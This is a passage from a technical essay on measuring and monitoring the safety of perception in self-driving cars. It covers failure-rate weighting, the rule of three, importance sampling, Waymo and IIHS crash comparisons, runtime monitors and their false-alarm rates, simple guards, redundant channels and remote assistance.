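A demand is an occasion on which perception has to respond acceptably, such as an approach to a pedestrian. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all driving conditions, of each condition's share of demands multiplied by the failure rate in that condition. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, uses the same weighting to define when a system is acceptably safe. Here is an example with three kinds of conditions:

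| Conditions | Share of demands | Failure rate | Failures per million demands overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 |
| Difficult | 9% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 |
| Rare | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

The total is 11.8 failures per million demands, and the rare conditions cause 85% of them. If those conditions make up 2% of demands instead of 1%, and ordinary ones make up 89%, the total rises by 85%, to 21.8. If the failure rate in ordinary conditions is twice as high as the team thought, the total rises by only 8%. The team should therefore put most of its effort into measuring how common the rare conditions are and how often the car fails in them.

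To estimate a failure rate to within about 10%, the team needs to see roughly 100 failures. If the system fails once in every 1,000 demands in rare conditions, that takes 100,000 such demands. Ordinary driving would supply that many only after 10 million demands, so seeking out the rare conditions is much faster.

A test set with equal numbers of demands from each row would give 337 failures per million, 29 times the true rate. Burton warns that counting failures in a test set treats all inputs as equally likely, so the set should reflect the mix expected on the road. He adds that nobody can fully know this mix for a task as complex as driving. The table has no row for a condition that nobody has thought of, so the total leaves out any failures it would cause.

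### The rule of three and road testing

Driving on public roads samples the operational profile directly, without anyone having to list the conditions. If dangerous events occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−λN). This falls to 5% when λN is about 3. After N miles without an event, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below

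3 / N.

Under the rule of three, 30 million miles without an event would give an upper bound of one event per 10 million miles.

The United States had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator. Showing that a driverless car is no worse would take 3 / (1.10 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 273 million miles without a death. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (2026), reports a lower rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to 294 million miles. But first-half rates tend to be lower than full-year rates. In 2013, for instance, they were 1.05 and 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities*.

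Kalra and Paddock made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), cite it for the conclusion that evaluating a self-driving car would take hundreds of millions of miles, which they call impractical. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about that far, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

If one death occurs during the test, the required distance rises from 273 to 431 million miles, because the upper bound rises from 3/N to 4.74/N. Showing that the car's death rate is at most a fifth of the human rate would take almost 1.4 billion miles without a death. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, recommends testing for three to ten times the average distance between serious accidents. If a serious accident happens once per 100 million miles, the upper end is a billion miles, or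 about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

The rule also assumes that the software and the kind of driving stay the same throughout the test, and that the observations are independent. A detector that finds the pedestrian in all of 3,000 separate approaches has a miss rate below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. But 3,000 video frames of the same ten pedestrians are closer to ten observations than to 3,000.

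### When every surprise is different

Test miles also reveal faults that engineers can repair, but the benefit depends on how many kinds of fault there are. Koopman compares two cars that each encounter an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average.

One car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. In a billion test miles, each kind appears about ten times, and the chance of missing any given kind is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Engineers will almost certainly see all 100 and can repair them.

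The other car can meet 100,000 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. In a billion test miles, engineers would see only about 995 of them, or 1%. If they fixed all 995, the average distance between surprises would grow from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Both cars would meet about 1,000 surprises in the billion miles, so we can distinguish them only by how often the same kinds of surprise repeat, not by their failure rate. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the share of surprises so far whose kind has appeared only once, a statistical result called the Good–Turing estimate. After 100 million miles, that share would be about 37% for the car with 100 kinds and nearly 100% for the other. A team could calculate this share from its own test records, but it would have to decide which surprises count as the same kind.

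Koopman's calculation assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise, but a detector retrained to find people in yellow raincoats might also find people in yellow safety vests. Even if each repair removed ten kinds, the second car would meet a surprise every 1.11 million miles. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a blog post, concludes that a long list of rare surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, finding failures and fixing them. It recommends also using road data to identify whole classes of unusual situations, and building cars that can detect when they have met a surprise.

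Liu and Feng disagree with this emphasis on how the surprises are distributed. They argue that the main difficulty, which they call the "curse of rarity", is that dangerous events are rare and depend on a vast number of variables. They are right about measuring a failure rate. But Koopman's two cars have the same failure rate and very different prospects for improvement, so the distribution matters for repairs.

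Rarity also makes training harder. A training algorithm uses small batches of examples to estimate how to adjust the model. If one example in a million shows a dangerous event and a batch contains 1,000 examples, about 999 in 1,000 batches contain none. Liu and Feng prove that in this case, the algorithm's estimate has at least a million times the variance it would have if the algorithm used only the dangerous examples. Their proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the estimate on average. A pedestrian detector learns a great deal from ordinary pedestrians, so the true increase in variance is probably smaller.

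They also point out that failures get harder to find as the car improves. If a team makes failures ten times rarer, finding the next one takes ten times as many miles.

### Importance sampling

Simulating ordinary driving is too slow a way to estimate how often rare failures happen, even though simulated miles cost less than real ones. If a drive fails with probability μ, the relative error of an estimate of μ from N random drives is about 1/√(Nμ). If μ is one in a million, a relative error of 10% takes 100 million simulated drives, and 1% takes 10 billion.

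Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road, then corrects for this. Unlike a search for individual failures, it gives a failure rate. The formula is

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ fail(x) × p(x) / q(x),

where the sum covers all N simulated drives. For each drive x, fail(x) is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it does not, p(x) is the probability of that drive in service, and q(x) is its probability in the test. The ratio p/q is the drive's weight.

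Suppose dense fog occurs on one drive in 10,000 and the car fails on 1% of foggy drives, so fog causes a failure on one drive in a million. An engineer simulates 10,000 drives, half of them in fog. Each foggy drive has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of the 5,000 foggy drives fail, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is one in a million. The relative error is about 14%, and simulating 20,000 drives would reduce it to 10%. Plain sampling would need 5,000 times as many drives to reach the same error.

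### A low estimate that looks precise

Suppose the car also fails on one clear-weather drive in 100,000 because it misses people wearing yellow. The true failure rate is then about 11 in a million. But the test includes only 5,000 clear drives, so there is a 95% chance that none of them fails. In that case, the engineer still reports one failure in a million, with a relative error of 14%. The estimate is eleven times too low, but the relative error doesn't reflect this because it is calculated only from the failures that the test found.

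By the rule of three, finding no failures in 5,000 clear drives means only that the failure rate in such weather is below 6 in 10,000. That limit is 600 times the reported estimate. An engineer should therefore report an upper bound that allows for failures the test did not find.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a 2026 method that calculates such a bound. The method first fits a statistical model to estimate roughly where the failures lie. It then draws a share α of the test cases from that region and the rest from normal operation, a combination called a defensive mixture. Every case keeps at least 1 − α of its normal probability, so no weight can exceed 1 / (1 − α). With α = 0.9, for example, the largest possible weight is 10. This limit keeps a few heavily weighted cases from dominating the result.

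In simulations of a drone and of one car following another, the method gave tighter bounds than plain sampling. DNV, a company that assesses technical risk, notes that the bound depends on how realistic the simulator is and on having the right operational profile. Liu and Feng add that importance sampling can become very inefficient in complex traffic, so many methods handle only short scenes with few road users.

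### Simulating the perception errors

A perception-error model replaces the detector in simulation, which avoids the gap between simulated and real images. It takes facts about the scene, such as an object's distance and type, and gives the probability that the real detector would find the object. In each frame, the simulator uses that probability to determine at random whether the car detects the object.

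In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) built such a model from 37,498 labelled objects in real traffic images. It used each object's type, position and direction, and how much of it was hidden. They then simulated a car following 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h when the car in front braked. They counted any gap below 2 metres as a crash.

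A crash required a long run of missed detections, so it was extremely unlikely. Innes and Ramamoorthy compared three ways of sampling. The first used the perception-error model's own probabilities. The second, a crude form of importance sampling, gave every detection a 50% chance. The third, an adaptive method, used ten rounds of 100 simulations to learn which misses lead to crashes. It kept detection rates almost normal at safe distances and made misses more common as the cars got closer.

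| Method | Crashes in final simulations | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | none |
| 50% detection | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 50% detection, more runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With 50% detection and 100 runs, the standard error is 18% of the estimate, compared with 76% for the adaptive method, but the estimate is lower than the adaptive method's by a factor of about 10³³. Most of the simulated crashes involved misses at distances where the real detector almost never fails, so their weights were practically zero, and the test rarely produced the more likely crashes. With ten times as many runs, the estimate rose by a factor of about 18,000, far beyond its original error bar.

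The adaptive estimate may also be too low, since no one could run enough plain simulations to check it. Like the model by Cleaveland and colleagues, the perception-error model treats misses as independent even when they share a cause that is not among its inputs. If a dirty lens blinded the detector throughout one drive in a million, crashes would be about 200 million times more likely than the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model leaves out weather, time of day and reflections, which also affect detection. A team can use this method to compare two braking rules, but a figure like 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is not a credible crash rate for a real car.

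### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Crash counts from real roads don't depend on a simulator. Waymo regularly publishes its crash counts, which run to June 2026 and cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The counts include all crashes, regardless of fault.

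| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 |

The figure for serious injuries is based on three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

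The human rate for any injury includes an adjustment for crashes not reported to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32% of injury crashes. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%, so it does not explain most of the difference. The pedestrian results are the most relevant to perception. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

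The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, separately compared crashes of driverless Waymo cars with police-reported crashes of human drivers. For this study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Many describe trivial contacts, so for each one they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles.

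| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent than for human drivers. The study is not fully independent of Waymo, because it relies on the company's mileage figures and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written guidelines with Waymo researchers for such comparisons. But it used its own definition of a crash and its own human benchmark, and still found a large reduction.

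Some of the detailed results are too uncertain to be useful. Austin had only two crashes. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, 1.19 times the human rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Fifty million miles was therefore too little driving to show whether the cars were better or worse than people at avoiding cyclists. Waymo's later and larger data show 86% fewer crashes with injured cyclists.

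The estimated reduction in crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on the comparison group. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the small reduction there may reflect inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable. The choice of area probably matters too, because Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city, while the human figures of Teoh and colleagues also cover Oakland and other surrounding places. Their human rate is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco, which concentrates on the streets its cars use, is about 4.6 even without the adjustment for unreported crashes. The reduction in injury crashes there is 76% in the IIHS data and 90% in Waymo's. The evidence that crashes fell is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

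Streetsblog USA also considers the human average far too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues agree that a crash rate below it does not make a car "safe", because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models. The extra safety features in newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. No one has made a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

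Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 had nobody inside. This probably accounts for part of the reduction in injuries. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries.

These results apply only to Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes for Cruise but had no mileage for the company. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

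### Fragile models and few crashes

Laboratory tests find errors on images very close to ordinary ones, but Waymo's cars rarely injure anyone. These findings are compatible because the tests show that failures exist, whereas crash rates measure how often failures, together with everything else that goes wrong on the road, end in a crash.

Perception errors can greatly outnumber crashes. At an average of 15 mph, a car takes about 67,000 hours to drive a million miles, and a camera that takes 10 images a second would record 2.4 billion images over that distance. If a detector missed a visible pedestrian in one of every 100,000 images, it would make 24,000 errors. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, including about 0.03 that injure a pedestrian.

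Most single errors are harmless because a tracker fills short gaps in detection, another sensor detects the object, or the car still has room to stop. Ordinary noise almost never matches the smallest change that causes a network to make an error. Researchers mostly test public models rather than the ones in commercial cars.

Waymo also limits where its cars drive. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance, and the published comparison excludes freeways. In unusual situations, the car can request information from a remote employee. The crash rate therefore describes the whole service, and it could be low even with a fragile perception model if the rest of the system compensates.

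Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the difficult situations that people face, because otherwise its crash rate would be higher. This argument is convincing for situations that arise every few million miles, such as another driver running a red light, but much weaker for rarer ones. If a dangerous situation occurs once in a billion miles, there is a 76% chance that Waymo's cars never encountered it in their 271.3 million miles.

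### New cities and new software

A new city changes the operational profile even if the software stays the same. Suppose the car from the first example moves to a place where rare conditions make up 5% of demands instead of 1%, and ordinary conditions make up 86%. Its failure rate more than quadruples, from 11.8 to 51.8 per million, although it performs exactly as before in each condition. Waymo says its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash rate nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. Teoh and colleagues likewise warn that their results may not apply to future locations.

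Engineers can prepare by recording how often each condition occurs in the new city while a human drives, then recalculating the total. This works only for conditions in which they already know the car's failure rate. If the city has snow and the table doesn't cover it, they have to add a row and measure the car's failure rate in snow.

New software poses the opposite problem, because the city stays the same but the failure rates may change. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, since separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. Combining them could hide a serious fault. Suppose a new version drives 20 million miles and causes serious-injury crashes at ten times the previous rate. It would be expected to cause about two, with an 11% chance of none. If two occurred, the combined rate would still be more than 90% below that of human drivers.

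More frequent outcomes give earlier warning. At the current rate, there would be about 13 crashes with any injury in 20 million miles. A version that doubled the rate would have about 27, which a company would probably notice. But a fault that caused only rare, severe crashes would barely change that count, so Waymo does not use its crash record to approve new software. It evaluates each version before release and uses the crash data afterwards to check whether its evaluation process works.

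## Detecting a crossing while the car is driving

Tests before release and crash records after it both leave part of the boundary unmapped. A runtime monitor checks during driving whether the perception output can be trusted. If it can't, the monitor triggers a safer response, such as slowing down. Engineers then don't have to know in advance where the whole boundary lies, as long as the monitor detects a crossing early enough for the car to respond.

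Engineers test a perception system by comparing its output with labels. These labels aren't available while the car is driving, so a monitor has to infer errors from indirect signals.

### Signals of a possible error

The model's own confidence in each detection is the signal that takes the least extra computation. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of detections that are correct, so about 90% of detections with a confidence of 0.9 should be right. If only 70% are right, the model is overconfident, and a monitor that accepts these detections lets through three times as many errors as its designers expect.

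The National Academies describe one correction, temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. If the score for "pedestrian" is 4 points above the score for "background", the confidence is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.98. With T = 2, the gap shrinks to 2 points and the confidence to 0.88. Engineers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled images, which takes little data because T is a single number. For forecasts of movement, a car could adjust T while driving, since a pedestrian's true path becomes known within seconds.

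Calibration corrects the overall level of confidence but does not identify which detections are wrong. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two detections has the higher confidence, so a high-confidence error still ranks above a low-confidence correct detection. A value of T chosen using clear-weather data may also be wrong in fog, and Koopman warns that learned models tend to be overconfident on edge cases. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) point out in *TRIM* that if the detector misses a pedestrian completely, there may be no detection to attach a confidence to.

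An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task. If five detectors give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.10, their average of 0.60 doesn't show how sharply they disagree. A monitor can treat that disagreement as a warning. Running five detectors takes about five times as much computing as running one. The method also fails when all five miss the pedestrian, which is more likely if they trained on the same recordings.

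A monitor can also measure how far an input lies from the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple version that calculates four properties of each image, including its brightness and how many edges it has. It raises an alarm if any of them falls at either extreme of the range in the training images. Other monitors compare the model's internal features. The National Academies note that this works only if the features of a new kind of object differ from those of familiar ones.

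A monitor can detect inconsistency over time without reference data by checking whether labels flip, objects vanish or boxes jump. Such a check would have caught the flicker in Tempe but not the stable error in Philadelphia. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a perception system that constantly predicts its next sensor readings and investigates large prediction errors. For instance, if a vehicle it has been tracking disappears, the system could infer that an undetected white truck is hiding it, and slow down or change lanes.

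Sensors can also disagree with each other. If lidar measures a solid object 30 metres ahead and the camera model reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. The monitor still has to decide which to believe, and some disagreements are harmless, such as lidar reflections from heavy spray. (Changes in a driving model's written explanation are another possible signal, but so far only in laboratory comparisons with a clean image.)

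### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors detect unfamiliar inputs, but safety depends on whether the output is wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) explains why the two are different. A monitor that detects unfamiliarity can raise an unnecessary alarm when the model is right about an unfamiliar image, and it can miss an error when the image is familiar.

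In one example, a network classifies small photographs with 93.7% accuracy. Brightening the photographs by a factor of two lowered its accuracy to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected every brightened photograph would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught. A monitor that accepted every original photograph would let through the 6.3% of answers that are wrong.

The cause of an error affects which monitor can find it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with a traffic sign detector for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain (ODD), so a check of the car's location could rule it out. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD but appears in few training images, so a measure of unfamiliarity might detect it. The detector may also have failed to learn a sign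 that appears in many training images. Because that sign looks familiar, only a monitor that checks for wrong outputs might catch the error.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a detector that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The detector made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Their results are enough to calculate what share of those errors each monitor caught and what share of the good images it rejected.

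| Monitor | Errors caught | Good images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle within the ODD | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties within the training range | 20% | 19% |
| Model's features resemble those of correct detections | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same percentage in both columns. The first two monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors, and the combination was not much better. Most of the gain from combining them came from rejecting more images, although the monitors did complement each other in the errors they caught, as Dario and colleagues emphasise.

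The results changed when the team added noise to the images. With the mildest noise, the monitor of image properties rejected 99.8% of images, although the detector was correct on 68% of them. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor of the model's features caught only about 6% of those errors. That monitor depends on the same network as the detector, so noise can disrupt both.

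Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor directly on examples of failure. It compares a person detector's features with those of a general-purpose vision model and predicts whether the detector has missed anyone. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one, which is 50% for guessing. On everyday photographs, three measures of unfamiliarity scored between 52% and 54%, while the trained monitor scored 93%.

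With the monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. The benefit was much smaller in bad weather, where the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion also gives a figure of 85% for unfamiliar kinds of image, but its results average 34% on them. Most of these images are artworks such as cartoons and sketches. A monitor trained on failures therefore works best on failures similar to those in its training data. None of these tests used driving scenes.

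Yatbaz and colleagues did use driving data. Their monitor uses the internal features of a lidar detector and is designed to detect frames in which the detector misses at least one road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The detector missed at least one in 15% of 6,019 test frames. The last column below is based on that share.

| Bad frames detected | False alarms on good frames | Alarms that are genuine |
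|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

Even at the strictest setting in the table, nearly three out of four alarms are false. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704. The detector's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain both more objects to miss and more objects detected with high confidence. Many of the misses may have been harmless, since a hidden parked car counts the same in the test as a pedestrian in the lane.

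Published rates are easy to misread because papers define them differently. Yatbaz and colleagues report how often the monitor raises false alarms on good frames when it detects 95% of bad ones. *ALOOD* (2026), which concerns unfamiliar objects in lidar data, reports missed alarms instead. Its "false positive rate" at 95% is the share of unfamiliar objects that the monitor wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

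### Why most alarms are false

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be hundreds of times lower than the rates in the lidar test. At 10 frames a second, it would still cause a false alarm every 1,000 frames on average, or every 100 seconds.

Suppose one frame in a million contains a real error and the monitor catches 95% of them. Over a million frames, or about 28 hours of driving, the monitor raises an average of 0.95 genuine alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. Catching every error would hardly change this ratio. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million frames for half of the alarms to be genuine.

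A car that brakes hard every 100 seconds is unusable, so developers are tempted to weaken the braking response. Uber made this compromise in Tempe by delaying braking for one second.

The usual remedy for false alarms is to require an alarm in several consecutive frames. This makes them far rarer if they are independent from one frame to the next. The table assumes a real error that lasts for many frames and a car travelling at 15 m/s.

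| Frames required | Average time between false alarms | Chance of an alarm at the earliest possible frame | Distance travelled while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 95% | 0 m |
| 2 | 28 hours | 90% | 1.5 m |
| 3 | 3 years | 86% | 3.0 m |

The car in the earlier braking example had 0.42 seconds to spare, and waiting for two more frames would use up almost half of that. At 17 m/s it would have only 0.05 seconds, less than the time between two frames.

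The three-year figure is also far too optimistic, because whatever causes a false alarm, such as glare, usually lasts longer than a tenth of a second. If half of false alarms continue into each next frame, a quarter last at least three frames, so requiring three frames removes only three quarters of the false alarms.

A running total can take into account both how large errors are and how long they last. Suppose a car's forecasts of other road users' positions are normally off by 0.3 metres. In each frame, a monitor adds the latest error minus 0.6 to a total that can't fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the total exceeds 1. Normal errors keep the total at zero. If errors rise to 0.9 metres, the total grows by 0.3 per frame and the alarm goes off in the fourth frame. A single error of 2 metres sets it off immediately.

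*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) evaluates monitors of forecast errors by the delay before an alarm and the mean time to a false alarm. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses the same measures and notes that stricter control of false alarms often means a longer delay. The smaller the rise in errors relative to their normal variation, the harder it is to detect. Monitoring forecast errors also adds a delay of its own, because the car can check a forecast for one second ahead only after that second has passed.

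### Simple guards

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather check a learned model with a guard, a simple component built by conventional methods, than with a learned monitor. The guard would override the model when the model breaks a safety rule. They argue from what they call the dependability perspective, in which strong confidence in a critical component requires a near-complete understanding of how it works. Nobody has that understanding of a large neural network. In the opposing view, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, confidence comes from carefully training and testing the learned component itself.

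Guards work well when the safety rule is easy to check. If a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace, ordinary navigation equipment can detect when it is about to leave, and a conventional autopilot can turn it back. The rule "do not hit a pedestrian" is much harder to check because the guard must locate pedestrians, which usually takes learned perception. If the guard relies on the car's main perception model, it will miss the same pedestrians the model misses.

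One possible solution is a safeguard that detects obstacles without classifying them, such as a forward radar connected to the brakes. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash offer some support for this approach, but they assumed ideal sensors, and the Ford's radar and camera did not detect the stationary car in Philadelphia.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge other weaknesses. Emergency braking is abrupt and addresses only forward collisions, while one American classification of crashes has 37 categories. They cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. There is a good argument for keeping the guard's response simple, because at the last second only braking and swerving are useful, however the danger arose. But the guard still has to detect the danger, which is the difficult part.

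Bloomfield and Rushby's compromise is to add a layer between the main system and the emergency brake. In their example, the main system classifies an object on the road as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. Close up, the emergency system detects an unidentified obstruction and brakes hard. A middle layer with its own, simpler perception could have treated the object as a possible hazard earlier and changed lanes. This layer may use learned perception because its purpose is to make emergency braking rare, and safety does not depend on it. If the main system needs intervention once in 1,000 hours and the middle layer resolves 90% of those cases, the emergency brake activates once in 10,000 hours.

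They also suggest several simple guards for different settings, such as radar with braking in dense traffic and cameras with speed control on highways, plus a component that selects the right guard. This arrangement is easier to analyse than a large network, but it provides strong assurance only against hazards that one of the guards can detect, which may not include a pedestrian about to step out from behind a van.

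### Redundant channels and shared causes

A second complete perception channel offers broader protection than a simple guard. In theory, if each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 1,000,000 encounters.

Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed. By the rule of three, showing directly that the pair misses fewer than one in a million takes 3 million encounters without a joint miss. If the channels were independent, it would be enough to show that each misses fewer than one in 1,000, which takes only 3,000 encounters without a miss.

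Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a dark coat on an unlit road. These shared causes produce joint misses at a rate of 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The independent misses add less than one in a million. The pair is therefore about 100 times worse than it would be if all misses were independent, though still ten times better than one channel. A third channel with the same weakness would barely help. To get the joint rate down to about two in a million, engineers would have to reduce the shared causes to one in 1,000 of each channel's misses.

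In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) found that networks doing the same task made correlated errors. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to give the full saving in test data. The objects were three-dimensional handwritten digits, so the size of the effect could be quite different on the road.

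Bloomfield and Rushby go further and argue that no feasible test can establish independence to the level the multiplication requires. Some situations are hard to interpret, so every channel may fail on them. They mention the pedestrian who ended up under a Cruise robotaxi, and doubt that any test set had included such a case. They accept that diverse channels are generally more reliable than a single one, and that tests can support modest confidence in independence or reveal its absence. Engineers can look for shared causes by comparing the channels' misses. If one channel misses 1% of pedestrians overall but 10% of those the other misses, the errors are not independent.

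The car also needs a rule for combining the channels. If it brakes when either one detects a pedestrian, it misses a pedestrian only when both channels do, which is rare, but false alarms roughly double. If it brakes only when both detect one, false alarms become rare, but a miss by either channel is enough to cause a crash.

### Slowing, stopping and remote assistance

A correct alarm is useful only if the car has a safer option. Slowing down is often the best first response. In the earlier braking example, slowing from 15 to 10 m/s quadruples the number of frames the detector can miss. Slowing also does little harm when the alarm is false. Engineers can therefore set a sensitive threshold for slowing and a much stricter one for an emergency stop.

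Stopping can create a new danger. Suppose a monitor correctly detects that fog has degraded the cameras, and the car stops in a motorway lane. A driver behind it at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² travels 45 metres before braking and another 75 metres while braking, or 120 metres in total. If visibility is 100 metres, the driver hits the stationary car at about 15 m/s. If the car had slowed to 15 m/s, the same driver would have needed a gap of only about 41 metres to avoid it.

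A stationary car can also block a fire engine. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found similar disruptions, along with close calls involving pedestrians and cyclists. Counts of injury crashes leave out most such events. Moving out of the way can also be unsafe. In 2023, a Cruise car that had already stopped dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

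When neither driving on nor staying put is clearly safe, a robotaxi can ask a remote employee for help. Koopman considers these employees essential to safety and sets four conditions for the arrangement to work.

The car first has to detect that it needs help, which raises all the problems of monitoring again. The remote assistant then has to understand the situation, including what happened before the request. A live picture may not show that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or that someone is under the wheels. The assistant also needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds. A car at 15 m/s travels 300 metres in 20 seconds, so remote help can't replace emergency braking. Finally, the company has to keep assistants' mistakes rare, because the car often can't correct them. If an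 assistant mistakenly tells the car that a traffic light isn't red, the car may drive into the junction.

The first condition is probably the hardest to meet. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. At the police signals, the cars were right to stop but wrong to move again, so a monitor has to keep checking after the car has stopped.

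Koopman also warns of surges in demand. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each need help for two minutes once every two hours. On average, about 17 assistants are busy, and a team of 25 can usually cope. If a power cut switches off the traffic lights and 300 cars request help at once, the team needs 24 minutes to answer them all, while the waiting cars may block junctions. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no set response for as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond. A company therefore has to staff for the worst hour as well as the average one, and decide in advance what the cars will do when nobody answers.

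## Building the safety case and repeating it after retraining

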